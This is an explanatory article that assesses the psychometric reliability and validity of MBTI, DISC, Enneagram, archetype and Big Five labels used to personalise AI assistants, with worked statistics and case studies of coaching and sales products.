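# Psychometric validity of personality typologies used to tailor AI behaviour to users

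## What personality categories are and how they change an AI's answers

Personality-based tailoring means sorting an AI product's users by personality and changing its answers to suit them. Developers borrow the categories from schemes older than chatbots: the Myers-Briggs types, DISC, the Enneagram, archetypes and the Big Five. Whether the practice makes sense is largely a question for psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental characteristics and checks whether the measurements mean what people think they mean.

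Suppose an accountant tells an AI assistant that she is bored with her job and asks what to do next. The assistant keeps a user profile, a store of facts and assumptions about her that shapes its answers, and the profile lists her personality type as INTJ. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026), a paper on compressed language models, gives a stock description of INTJs as independent and far-sighted, and lists engineering, computing, law and scientific research as careers that appeal to them. Using a description like this, the assistant might suggest data engineering or a law degree, sketch a five-year plan and warn her about micromanaging bosses. If the profile listed ESFP instead, the opposite on all four letters, the same message might lead the assistant to propose event management or physiotherapy, talk about colleagues and atmosphere, and suggest trying the work for a few weekends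 before committing. Both answers would read well, and she could not tell from either one that her listed personality type had shaped it.

### The five schemes

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) is a questionnaire that gives each person one of 16 four-letter types. Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers, neither of them a psychologist, based it on the theory in Carl Jung's 1921 book *Psychological Types*, and the first version dates from 1943. Each letter records which side of a pair the person prefers. According to The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the questionnaire, the pairs cover where people get their energy (Extraversion or Introversion), what information they trust (Sensing for concrete facts, Intuition for connections and possibilities), how they decide (Thinking for logic, Feeling for values and the effect on people) and how they deal with the outside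 world (Judging for order and closure, Perceiving for open options). Intuition takes the letter N because Introversion already has the I. Jung had discussed the first three pairs in detail but only implied the fourth, which Briggs and Myers worked out.

DISC sorts people into four styles: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. It is common in sales and workplace training. The psychologist William Moulton Marston proposed the model in 1928. Everything DiSC's *Our Story*, the brand's account of its own past, lists his original names as Dominance, Inducement, Submission and Compliance. Marston never made a test. According to *History of DiSC®*, measurement began in the 1940s, when the industrial psychologist Walter V. Clarke built a questionnaire for selecting staff. Three of the names were later replaced with milder ones. According to Blind Spots Global's *The Evolution of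 DISC and the Blind Spot Assessment* (2025), a vendor's press release, inducement became influence, submission became steadiness and compliance became conscientiousness. Conscientiousness is also the name of a Big Five trait, but the shared name is not evidence that the two scales measure the same thing.

The Enneagram arranges nine types around a geometric figure and defines each by a supposed core motivation, such as a need to be right or a need for security. Its early history is disputed. Modern versions draw mostly on the Bolivian spiritual teacher Oscar Ichazo, who was teaching in the 1950s, and the Chilean psychiatrist Claudio Naranjo, who took up the ideas in the 1970s.

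An archetype is a named character role, such as "Navigator" or "Hero", that a product uses to label a person. Jung popularised the word, using it for figures that he thought recur in myths and dreams. Product designers use it far more loosely. No single list or test defines the archetypes, so any company can write its own set.

Psychologists derived the Big Five personality traits from adjectives in the dictionary. They reasoned that if a difference between people matters, speakers will eventually coin a word for it, an idea called the lexical hypothesis. They asked people to rate themselves and others on long lists of adjectives, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together, to sort the adjectives into five groups. Lewis Goldberg of the University of Oregon named these groups the Big Five. They are openness (curiosity, appetite for new ideas),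 conscientiousness (self-control, diligence), extraversion (energy, sociability), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood).

### Types and traits

MBTI, DISC, the Enneagram and archetype schemes are typologies, which put each person into one of a few named categories. The Big Five instead describes people by traits, each measured on a continuous scale. The Myers-Briggs Company compares types to handedness and traits to height. Most people favour one hand, and a left-hander does not simply have less right-handedness, whereas everyone has some height and people differ only in how much.

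The two approaches are more similar in practice, because type questionnaires also produce numbers. The answers to the extraversion questions add up to a score, and a cut-off turns the score into an E or an I. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a cut-off at 50, people who score 51 and 95 both get an E, while someone who scores 49 gets an I. Yet one or two different answers on another day could have swapped the letters of the people who scored 49 and 51.

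How much information splitting scores into two categories loses depends on how people differ. If people come in two kinds, scores should cluster towards both ends, with few near the cutoff. If most people score near the middle, the cutoff separates many people with similar scores, and the letter discards much of what the questionnaire measured. Type theory therefore predicts two clusters, which researchers can test with enough scores and have tested for the MBTI.

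This problem can also arise with a trait model. A developer who writes "high openness" into a user profile has reduced a Big Five score to a category, and the assistant cannot tell from that phrase whether the user scored 60 or 95.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same person the same result. Psychologists usually express it as a number between 0 and 1, and they check it in two ways. Internal consistency is how well a person's answers to related questions agree in a single sitting. If ten questions all measure extraversion, people who say they enjoy parties should also tend to say they start conversations. Retest reliability is how stable scores are over time. Someone who takes the questionnaire in March and again in May should get about the same score, unless she has changed.

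The usual figure for internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between them, r. In its standardised form:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten questions with an average correlation of .30 give an alpha of .81, and twenty such questions give .90. The Myers-Briggs Company notes that, by convention, a scale should have an alpha of at least .70. That threshold is fairly easy to reach with a long questionnaire, because extra questions raise alpha even when they are no better than the existing ones. Alpha also doesn't identify what the questions have in common.

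A personality scale can be more reliable than the type label derived from it. Suppose each of the four MBTI letters has a 90% chance of staying the same on a retest, independently of the others. The chance that the whole type stays the same is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. About a third of people would get a different type, and an assistant that stored only the type would start treating them as a different kind of person.

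A reliable measure is not necessarily valid for a given use. An adult's shoe size, for example, hardly changes from year to year but doesn't help a careers adviser. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the standard American reference, published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Strictly, then, the familiar names below describe kinds of evidence for a single judgement of validity.

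| Evidence | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Whether answers group as the theory predicts | Answers to Thinking–Feeling questions should go together and stay distinct from answers about Extraversion |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other measures of the same characteristic | A new extraversion scale should rank people much as an established one does |
| Predictive | Whether scores forecast a later outcome | Conscientiousness scores from the first week of a course should forecast who finishes it |
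| Incremental | Whether scores add to what the forecaster already knows | A type should improve a forecast of job satisfaction that already includes the person's interests and work history |

Evidence that a personality category adds information beyond what is already known matters more for an AI assistant than for a paper questionnaire, since the assistant already has the user's own words. If an accountant has written that she hates working alone, the E for extraversion in her personality type is useful only if it adds something to what she wrote.

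The definition also ties validity to a particular use, and AERA, APA and NCME call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Two colleagues who compare their MBTI types may learn something about how the other likes to work, and they can easily correct a wrong letter. The same letter is a much weaker basis for telling someone to leave accountancy, where a mistake is more harmful and slow to undo. The Myers-Briggs Company recommends the questionnaire for coaching and career exploration but rules it out for hiring or assigning people to roles, partly because it is obvious what the questions measure and a candidate could easily fake the answers. Under the testing standards, anyone who uses a score in a way its developer did not support has to supply the evidence for that use. This requirement probably applies to a company that writes MBTI types into an assistant's instructions.

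Tailoring advice also requires evidence that people with different labels benefit from different answers. AERA, APA and NCME point out that a test can predict how well people will do in each of two programmes without showing who would gain more from one than from the other. In the accountant example, tailoring assumes that people with the INTJ label do better with the INTJ answer than with the ESFP answer, and that the reverse is true for ESFPs. If everyone does better with the same answer, even an accurate label is useless for tailoring.

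### From a score to an effect on the user

Five links connect a measurement of the accountant's personality to anything that happens in her career, and each can break.

Tailoring an AI to a user's personality begins with a score, which comes either from a questionnaire or from software that estimates personality from what the user writes. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a profile that starts as a set of empty categories. A large language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies, fills them in and revises them as conversations go on. A questionnaire can fail because its questions are poor or because users answer as the people they would like to be. Software that works from messages may also mistake an accountant's professional habits for her character, or a bad week for a gloomy temperament.

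The score then becomes a label. Besides the trouble with cut-offs, this step can remove a safeguard. The Myers-Briggs Company holds that nobody should receive only four letters. People should also get an interpretation, read the description of the type and decide for themselves which type fits best. Software that infers and stores a type skips this process, unless its developers give users a way to object.

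Next the label enters the prompt, which is the text the model receives along with the user's question, or a memory that feeds later prompts. One memory prompt, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), tells the model to keep a running account of the user's personality in at most 20 sentences and to consult it when responding. Labels in such a memory can become outdated. In an experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the memory has one field for direct observations and another for personality traits, and the instructions forbid removing an entry unless a new message directly contradicts it. The researchers chose that wording to imitate commercial systems, which tend to keep entries, and they acknowledge that it builds accumulation into the test. Under such a rule, a guess from the first week could survive for a year, because few people ever write a sentence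 that directly contradicts "introverted".

The model then has to change its answer by a sensible amount. How much it changes depends largely on the surrounding instructions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains two contrasting sets. One tells the assistant to use a memory only where it is clearly relevant. The other tells it always to look for a connection and, if it finds none, to adapt at least its tone and level of detail. A stored INTJ type might change only career advice under the first set, but could affect even an answer about tax law under the second. The model may also ignore what it has stored. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests for this by comparing answers from a system with memory and one without, and records a failure if the user's preference has made no discernible difference. Users can't easily run this test themselves. ChatGPT can list sources that contributed to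 a personalised reply, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show every factor.

The last link is the effect on the user. The accountant may make a better choice, make a worse one or ignore the advice. She may also enjoy an answer that seems tailored to her, and a satisfaction rating cannot separate that enjoyment from help. Each link needs its own evidence, because a sound questionnaire can still lead to useless advice, and a user may like the advice even if the questionnaire measured nothing.

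### The user's profile and the assistant's personality

In AI products, "personality" can also mean the manner of the assistant itself. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) divide the research into role-playing, where the model takes on a persona such as a doctor or a game character, and personalisation, where the model takes account of the user's persona. ChatGPT's selectable personalities, which include Professional, Friendly and Cynical, are a form of role-playing. OpenAI defines them as style and tone, with no effect on what the model can do. A user who picks Cynical is choosing how the assistant sounds, and that choice is only weak evidence that the user is cynical.

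Personality matching combines the two meanings. A developer fits the assistant's style to the user's profile, such as a brisk manner for a user with a high dominance score. An experiment is relevant to matching only if different users do better with different assistants, so one in which everyone prefers the friendlier assistant is evidence only about friendliness.

A wrong or crude profile may only make some answers slightly odd, but there is reason to suspect three more serious harms. The first is manipulation, because a company that can guess what motivates a person can tailor its persuasion accordingly, which researchers call psychological targeting. The second is stereotyping, in which the model responds to the category and overlooks the individual, so that an accountant with ESFP in her profile never hears about an engineering course she would have enjoyed. The third is that a label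 may confirm itself. If the assistant keeps treating her as a people person, she may take a job that requires her to be sociable, behave that way, and so give the system new evidence that the label was right.

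## What products say they do with personality categories

Companies that sell AI coaching or sales software often advertise their use of personality labels. Their web pages and help centres are fairly good evidence of how they designed a product and what they promise buyers, but much weaker evidence that the labels are accurate or the advice helps, because the seller chooses which figures to publish. The pages also can't show how common the practice is, because a company that sells personality tests has a reason to advertise its labels, while a general assistant might store "introverted" about a user without anyone advertising it.

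### Cloverleaf's AI coach

Cloverleaf sells employers coaching software with an AI coach that answers employees' questions about themselves and their colleagues and also sends unprompted advice. The coaching starts from questionnaires. In *Fueling Cloverleaf's AI Coach*, Miller (2026) recommends that teams begin with DISC, the Enneagram and 16 Types, and use each to answer a different question about the person. Cloverleaf's *Behavioral Assessments* lists the older questionnaires these tests are based on. The completion times are from Cloverleaf in 2024.

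| Test | Question it should answer | Questionnaire behind it | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | How do I respond to challenges, pace and working with others? | The Cleaver Company's version of DISC | 5–7 minutes | Scores on four styles |
| Enneagram | Why do I react as I do under pressure? | An adaptation of the Riso-Hudson Enneagram Type Indicator | 10–15 minutes | A ranking of the nine types |
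| 16 Types | How do I take in information and decide? | A variant of the Keirsey Temperament Sorter | 5–7 minutes | A four-letter code |

16 Types gives the same kind of code as the MBTI but is a different questionnaire. Cloverleaf considers it an improvement because its questions are about observable behaviour rather than thoughts and feelings, as in the MBTI. People still report on their own behaviour, though, so they can still give flattering answers.

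Suppose the accountant's employer buys Cloverleaf. She spends 20 to 30 minutes on the three questionnaires and receives her results, which may include a nickname, such as "The Counselor" in one of Cloverleaf's sample profiles. The software combines her results with data on whom she is working with, recent changes in the organisation recorded in its personnel system, and what she has already worked on with the coach. When she has a meeting in her calendar, the software sends her a tip about the people who will be there through Slack, Teams or email.

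Peterson's *How to Use Cloverleaf's Discover* explains that a user can also ask for advice by typing a question into a search bar, such as why she struggles with delegation or how to give a named teammate feedback. The software bases its answer on her test results and, for questions about a teammate, on the teammate's results too. She can then press a button for suggested next steps. The coach has no name or persona, so the personality labels change its advice but not its manner.

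Another feature, role play, uses a colleague's test results to simulate them so that the user can rehearse a difficult conversation. A sample screen from Cloverleaf shows a practice session with "Kai Wilson", a score of 4.2 and a note that Kai prefers respectful phased plans and objective criteria. Here the personality label describes the colleague rather than the user. If Kai's results are wrong, the user has practised with an inaccurate simulation, and Kai can't correct it because he never saw the rehearsal.

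Cloverleaf also offers a connection that carries its profile data into Claude, Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, so a seven-minute questionnaire could influence answers from an assistant that the questionnaire's designers never had in mind.

Miller argues that using several tests makes the coach more helpful and precise by giving it more "behavioral context". This is true only if each test adds something the others missed. A sociable person will probably score high on both extraversion in 16 Types and influence in DISC, so the coach receives the same information twice and may treat the repetition as confirmation. Miller describes five combinations of tests, for purposes such as motivation and collaboration, but reports no comparison between advice based on three tests and advice based on one.

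Cloverleaf also argues against taking these questions to an ordinary chatbot. When an employee complains about a colleague, the chatbot has only her account and no other information about him, so it can agree with her but can't tell her how he will react. This is a real problem, but the colleague's questionnaire results don't provide his side of the dispute. They might suggest that he likes objective criteria, but they can't show that he missed a deadline because his manager changed the brief.

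AI's role in the product seems to have grown. In 2025 Cloverleaf still described its tips as the work of its own staff and said that generative AI used no customer data. Cloverleaf's *Our AI Philosophy* now describes AI that adapts the coaching to each situation and uses names, job titles, relationships and meeting details, which the company anonymises "whenever possible". Elsewhere Cloverleaf says that no personal information passes to AI models. Both statements could be true if the software removes identifying details before any text reaches a model, but "whenever possible" leaves room for exceptions. An employee would struggle to tell from these statements what information about her a model receives.

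Cloverleaf reports that 86% of users see better team performance within 30 days and that one large consumer-goods company saved $2 million. The first figure reflects users' own opinions and has no comparison group, so any improvement could come from the personality labels or from a daily reminder to think about one's colleagues. Even a large benefit wouldn't show that the Enneagram had contributed to it. Cloverleaf could test whether the profiles matter by giving some teams tips based on shuffled profiles.

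Cloverleaf says that tests on its own users found adequate reliability and structure for its DISC questionnaire, but it cites no published study and invites readers to get in touch. For its Enneagram questionnaire, it cites three outside studies. One is from 1983, five years before the date Cloverleaf gives for the first Enneagram measure, so that study can't have tested the questionnaire now in use.

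Test publishers have built similar assistants. Gallup offers one that tailors its answers to a subscriber's profile on CliftonStrengths, a test of 34 possible strengths. Assessments 24x7 launched a coach in 2025 that draws on DISC and other results. Merlin, an AI coach from another coaching vendor, Risely, gives people a DISC style after a conversation of about ten minutes instead of a questionnaire.

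### Sales tools that profile the buyer

Humantic AI and Crystal label people who may never have used their products. For example, a salesperson who wants to sell software to the accountant can give Humantic AI her LinkedIn address, Twitter handle or email address and get back a DISC profile and Big Five scores within seconds. The salesperson can then adapt the message to her, from the subject line to the tone. The accountant answers no questions and may never learn that the profile exists.

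In November 2024 Crystal said that its software reads job titles, skills, interests and industries on LinkedIn, and uses a database of several hundred thousand personality test results to determine what each item suggests. "Therapist" counts towards steadiness (13.23) and against dominance (−6.16). Skills in accounting and finance count heavily towards conscientiousness (18.01), so the accountant's profession alone would push her towards the C style, even if the work bores her.

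Crystal calls these numbers correlations but doesn't explain their scale, and a correlation coefficient can't exceed 1. Among the job titles it lists, publicist has the highest score for conscientiousness, at 28.97, and skills in import and export have exactly the same score. Identical scores for unrelated items may mean that each figure is based on only a handful of test-takers.

Crystal puts its accuracy at about 85%, or 95% when the person has also taken a test, "according to self and peer-reporting". That seems to mean that people, or their acquaintances, agreed with the profile. Such agreement is easy to get because people tend to accept vague, widely applicable descriptions as accurate about themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. A harder test would ask people to pick out their own profile from several. Independent researchers have audited both companies' products,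 and the audit results are better evidence of accuracy than the seller's figures.

In September 2025 Humantic AI said that personalised messages raise response rates from 15% to 50%, and that sellers who adopt its software close 16.2% more deals on average. Sellers who buy such a tool may already be keener than those who don't, which could explain some of the difference in deals. The company also says that only 7% of sales staff research their prospects properly and that doing so brings 40% more revenue. If so, much of the software's benefit could come from knowing anything at all about the buyer, with the DISC style adding little.

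Bowser (2026), writing for the questionnaire publisher Extended DISC in *AI Personality Tools vs. DISC*, objects that AI tools infer personality while a questionnaire measures it, and that the tools' results shift with a person's mood or the wording of a question. A questionnaire also infers traits from a sample of answers, which weakens the first objection. The second is a claim about reliability, which researchers can test. Extended DISC competes with these tools, so the article, like Crystal's page, is not neutral.

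### ChatGPT's archetypes and tone settings

OpenAI's year-end recap for 2025, Your Year with ChatGPT, also gave users an archetype, along with a poem and an award, but apparently for fun. A TechRadar reporter was a Navigator (*ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list*). According to India Weekly, 22.9% of users were Navigators, including one who earned the label by experimenting with ChatGPT and comparing it with rival chatbots. The Opinions and Conditions blogger was a Strategist (*Ask Anything*), as were about 3.6% of users.

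eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users* describes the archetypes as based on usage patterns, which makes them a poor guide to personality. The TechRadar reporter covers AI for a living, and the recap noted how often he tested and compared models. Anyone with that job might have come out as a Navigator.

OpenAI's official FAQ, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, presents the recap as an optional look back at the year and mentions neither the archetypes nor any effect on later answers. The recap works only for people who have switched on saved memories and chat history, and ChatGPT keeps the finished recap as an ordinary conversation. A later reply could therefore, in principle, draw on an archetype such as "Navigator", like anything else in the user's history. But OpenAI gives no sign that it designed the label for that purpose, whereas Cloverleaf's coach depends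 on its labels.

OpenAI had apparently not released a 2026 recap by 6 December 2026, though its 2025 recap came out in December. Some users were making their own. *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026), from the Turkish news outlet TGRT Haber, describes a ChatGPT prompt for summarising the year's conversations by interests, frequent topics, goals and milestones.

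Tone settings, such as ChatGPT's Cynical style, don't classify the user, so there is no label to get wrong. Zonted's *I Made GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok Take the DISC Test*, a post on a small personal site, combines tone settings with personality labels. It offers text files that people can paste into an AI agent's instructions according to their DISC style. A dominant user gets a sharper, more decisive agent, and an influence-style user gets a warmer one. But a user who wants a decisive agent could ask for one, so the DISC label is useful only if it leads to a better tone than she would choose herself.

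### Limits that test publishers set

The publishers of the best-known tests permit much less than some of these products offer. The Myers-Briggs Company's *Ethical Principles for MBTI Practitioners* lets clients judge which type fits them and requires that they take the questionnaire voluntarily and know its purpose. The results are confidential, and only the client can decide to share them. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Ethical Use of the MBTI® Assessment* supports the company's rule against hiring by type and notes that the questionnaire does not measure ability, competence or skill. ATD, an association for workplace trainers, also objects that widespread use in hiring would damage the open discussion and trust that the MBTI relies on.

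Everything DiSC, a brand of the publisher Wiley, has similar rules. In guidance updated in August 2026, it excludes use for hiring, screening, promotion and pay, and counts assigning tasks or opportunities by label as a misuse. It advises people to treat their results as hypotheses and test them against real behaviour. In SHRM's *How Accurate Are Personality Assessments?*, a consultant quotes one reason for the ban on screening from the DiSC website, which is that the test doesn't measure a skill or aptitude specific to any position.

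These rules cover only the publishers' own tests. As Assessments 24x7's *Certified in Everything DISC?* points out, Marston's model is in the public domain, so any company can sell a DISC test and decide what it is for. Thomas.co's *Why DISC Assessment Improves Hiring Accuracy (and Reduces Turnover)* recommends DISC for hiring, the use that Wiley excludes. Extended DISC also promotes its test for hiring, and Assessments 24x7's *Assessments 24×7 Launches AI Coach* (2025) lists hiring first among the decisions the coach is meant to improve.

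Cloverleaf uses neither the MBTI nor Wiley's questionnaire, so it probably isn't bound by either publisher's rules. The reasons for those rules still apply, because a four-letter code from a Keirsey questionnaire is no better a measure of skill than one from the MBTI. Much of the coaching stays within what the publishers allow. The Myers-Briggs Company's *Should Personality Assessments Be Used in Hiring?* (2021) describes the MBTI as validated for improving self-awareness, communication and teamwork, and preparing for a meeting with a colleague is close to those uses. But Miller also recommends the three-test foundation for assigning complementary roles and forming project teams, and Cloverleaf tells managers that the product will help them decide where to place people. Wiley warns against a very similar use of Everything DiSC.

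Cloverleaf is also looser about who sees and checks the results. It keeps an employee's coaching conversations from her manager, but teammates can see how she works. She chooses what to share within limits an administrator sets, and even the strictest setting connects her with her manager and team. Peterson adds that users don't need to understand their test results first, because the software interprets them. This skips the step in which MBTI clients confirm or reject their type.

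Humantic AI departs even further from the publishers' rules. It says one customer, Intellion Systems, uses its software to automate the psychometric assessment of job candidates. It also names as a customer Boardsi, which matches potential board members with executive teams. A candidate whose DISC style comes from a LinkedIn page may not have agreed to any test and may have no chance to dispute the label.

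## Psychometric studies of the MBTI

An assistant that stores "INTJ" for the accountant relies on four assumptions: the questions behind each letter measure the same thing, she would get the same letters if she answered them again, INTJs are a distinct kind of person, and knowing her type helps predict something about her. Researchers have tested all four for the MBTI, and the evidence is good for the first and gets weaker down the list. Most of it concerns the official questionnaire, so a company that writes its own four-letter test, or has software guess the letters, can't assume the MBTI's figures apply.

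### Internal consistency

Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, reviewed 193 studies from 1999 to 2024, with 57,170 participants in total, that used Form M, the version released in 1998. Most of the studies contributed only counts of how many people had each type. Only 10 contributed figures for internal consistency, which ranged from .845 to .921, well above the conventional minimum of .70.

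The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the MBTI, reports similar alphas of .87 to .89 for the current version in a global sample of 16,773 people. Reliability has sometimes been lower on the Thinking–Feeling scale. The Myers and Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* cites a 2002 meta-analysis in which reliability on that scale ranged from .64 to .87 across studies.

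The questionnaire's length helps raise its alpha. Form M has 93 questions, or about 23 for each letter, and 23 questions give an alpha of .90 when the average correlation between them is only .28. *Can you trust the MBTI assessment?*, a defence by Hackston, the company's head of thought leadership, reports an average alpha of .89 for the MBTI, equal to that of the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a Big Five questionnaire, and higher than the .79 for DiSC. The NEO inventory reaches .89 with only 12 questions per trait. Even so, the MBTI's scales are clearly consistent enough for ordinary research.

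Alpha can't show that the questions form four separate scales; that requires factor analysis. In *Unresolved Issues in the Dimensionality of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, Harvey, Murry and Stamoulis (1995) complained that such research was scarce and that some studies had questioned the four-scale scoring. The company points to a 2003 conference paper by Bess, Harvey and Swartz, who analysed managers' answers to 94 questions and found the four expected groups of questions. Those questions came from Form G, which Form M replaced in 1998. Erford and colleagues found no structural studies of Form M outside the publisher's manual. Four continuous traits would also produce four groups of questions, so the 2003 result isn't evidence for 16 types.

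### How often the letters change

The review by Erford and colleagues also included no retest studies from outside the manual, although it missed several from the early 2000s. An earlier systematic review kept seven of 221 potential MBTI studies, and only three of those had retest results that the reviewers could pool. The pooled retest correlations were .75 or higher for three scales and .61 for Thinking–Feeling. These figures are rough because results differed substantially across the three studies and most participants in the seven studies were of college age.

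The Myers-Briggs Company found higher test-retest reliability for the current version of the MBTI. When it retested 1,721 people within 15 weeks, the correlations were .86 for Extraversion–Introversion, .83 for Sensing–Intuition, .82 for Thinking–Feeling and .81 for Judging–Perceiving.

These are correlations between scores, whereas an assistant stores letters. To get from one to the other, suppose that scores on a scale follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the cut-off is the median, so half of all people get each letter. Suppose also that first and second scores are jointly normal with correlation r. The chance that someone lands on the same side of the cut-off both times is then

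P(same letter) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Measure both scores in standard deviations from the median. The second score then equals r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times some random noise. Plot the first score against the noise, and the cloud of points is circular, so a person is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The people who keep their letter occupy two opposite wedges of the plot, with angles that add up to π + 2 arcsin(r). Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula. With r = 0 the answer is 1/2, a coin toss, and with r = 1 everybody keeps the same letter.

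For r = .80, the chance of keeping each letter is about 80%. If the four scales are independent, the chance of keeping all four letters is .795⁴, or about 40%. With the systematic review's pooled correlations of .75 for three scales and .61 for Thinking–Feeling, it is about 32%. The table compares the formula's results with what the publisher observed. Where the publisher gives only a range of correlations, the calculation uses the lowest for all four scales, then the highest.

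| Retest data | Correlations | Same type, by the formula | Same type, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review, three pooled studies | .75 (three scales), .61 | 32% | Not reported |
| Current version, up to 15 weeks | .81 to .86 | 43% | Just over 50% |
| Form M, about a month | .94 to .97 | 63–72% | 65% |
| Form M, up to four years | .57 to .81 | 23–41% | Not reported |

The Form M figures come from a 2018 Myers-Briggs Company white paper, which takes the correlations and the observed rate from different publications. The white paper's one-month correlations look unusually high. *Is a veterinary student's performance on multiple-mini interviews affected by personality preferences?* (Chigerwe, Boudreaux and Ilkiw, 2019) quotes retest figures for Form M of .53 to .93 among men.

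For the current version, the formula underestimates the share of people who keep their type by at least seven percentage points, probably because of its assumptions. It assumes that each cut-off splits the group evenly, but more people keep their letter when, for example, 80% of the group is on one side. It also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and fewer people near the middle would mean fewer changes. Finally, it treats a change in one letter as unrelated to a change in another. If changes cluster in the same people, perhaps because some answered carelessly, more people would keep all four letters. Observed rates are therefore the better guide where they exist. The formula does show that people can change type often even when all four scales are reasonably reliable, because each scale is split in two and all four letters must match.

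Critics often say that half of people get a different type after five weeks. The Myers-Briggs Company traces this figure to a 1979 study and objects that it concerns a version long out of use. The objection is fair, but the company's own figure for the current version is almost the same, at somewhat longer intervals. The company also says that 90% of people keep at least three letters, and that random assignment would give the same type only 6.25% of the time. The MBTI easily beats random assignment, but a much harder baseline to beat is an assistant that ignores type and still has what the accountant wrote about her job.

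### Reliable scores and unreliable labels

Defenders of the MBTI reply that its continuous scores are about as reliable as those of other inventories. They are largely right, although Hackston gives an average retest correlation of .87 and the company's own table averages .83. The Myers-Briggs Company also says that when one letter changes, it is usually the one that was least clear to begin with. That is what the normal model predicts. For a retest correlation of .80, it gives these chances:

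| Distance of first score from the cut-off | Same letter on retest | All four letters the same, if every score is this far away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 55% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% |
| 1 | 91% | 68% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 98% |

A strong introvert will almost always be classified as an introvert again on a retest, but few people score far from the cut-off on every scale. In a normal distribution, 62% of people are more than half a standard deviation from the median. If the four scales are independent, only about 15% are that far from the median on all of them. Most people who receive a type therefore have at least one unreliable letter, and they can't tell which from a code such as "INTJ".

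Converting the scores to letters also lowers reliability. If the letters are coded as 0 and 1, their retest correlation is twice the chance of keeping the same letter, minus one. A scale with a retest correlation of .80 produces a letter with one of .59. The company's correlations of .81 to .86 fall to about .60 to .66, below the .70 that Hackston calls the general standard for a scale. The defence therefore supports the scores but mostly not the label. To keep more of the scores' reliability, a developer could store all four of them, or leave out any letter whose score was close to the cut-off.

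The company also replies, reasonably, that nobody reports how often people keep a whole profile of Big Five categories. If a developer split five independent traits at the median, each with a retest correlation of .80, only about 32% of users would stay in the same five categories when retested. Telling an assistant that a user has "high openness, low extraversion" and so on would therefore have the same problem as telling it "INTJ", even if the Big Five questionnaire was good.

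### Types or continuous scores

The white paper from The Myers-Briggs Company compares its questionnaire to a pregnancy test, since a person is either pregnant or not. If people were likewise either introverts or extraverts, a graph of their scores should have two peaks with a dip at the cut-off, rather than one peak near the middle.

The number of peaks in a distribution of MBTI scores does not show conclusively whether people fall into distinct types. Two equally large groups with normally distributed scores and the same spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so a single peak could hide two overlapping types. Even without distinct types, two peaks could come from an unrepresentative sample, such as one made up of salespeople and librarians, or from the scoring. In *Multimodal Score Distributions on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, Lord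 (1958) noted that MBTI scores had two or more peaks in some groups, and devised a statistical test of whether chance could account for them.

Hicks (1984), in *Conceptual and Empirical Analysis of Some Assumptions of an Explicitly Typological Theory*, found no second peak in the MBTI scores of 104 employees of a rural American school system, though the scores were flatter than a bell curve. The scoring rule in the version Hicks used hid the middle of the scale by doubling the difference between the two sides and adding one point, so nobody could score zero. Ties were rare, but people who were exactly tied still got a letter, and on Thinking–Feeling it depended only on their sex, with men assigned T and women F.

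Hicks also made the best case for types, arguing that whether behaviour changes abruptly at the cut-off matters more than whether scores have two peaks. Suppose that people who barely qualify as "Type A", the hard-driving personality once linked to heart disease, had as many heart attacks as extreme Type As, while people just below the cut-off had far fewer. Most psychologists would accept Type A as a real category even if the scores had one peak. Hicks looked for such a break in reading habits, because type theory describes intuitive people as more trusting of second-hand knowledge. Participants reported how many books they read in a year, and Hicks checked whether they had a public library card. Both measures changed sharply at the cut-off between Sensing and Intuition, and one also did at the cut-off between Extraversion and Introversion.

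This is evidence for types, but it is limited. The sample had only 104 people, few of them near the dividing line between types, so a sudden break is hard to distinguish from a steep slope. Type theory also holds that the letters interact, so that an introvert with a T differs from one with an F in ways that neither letter explains alone. Hicks found only weak signs of such interactions. This matters for AI products because a stock description of the INTJ presents the four letters as one coherent character.

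In *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, McCrae and Costa (1989) gave the MBTI and a Big Five questionnaire to 267 men and 201 women aged 19 to 93, and collected ratings from people who knew them. They found that the MBTI measured four fairly independent, continuous dimensions, and they found no support for either/or preferences or distinct types. They concluded that Jung's theory was either wrong or poorly captured by the questionnaire, and that the theory couldn't provide a sound basis for interpreting the results.

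Arnau, Green and colleagues (2003), in *Are Jungian Preferences Really Categorical?*, used a more direct method, taxometric analysis. One taxometric technique measures how strongly two signs of introversion correlate at each level of a third. If there are two kinds of people, the correlation should be strongest where the kinds are evenly mixed and close to zero where nearly everyone is of one kind, which produces a hump on a graph. If people differ only by degree, there should be no hump. Arnau and colleagues applied two taxometric techniques to the MBTI and two other Jungian questionnaires, and the preferences looked continuous in all three.

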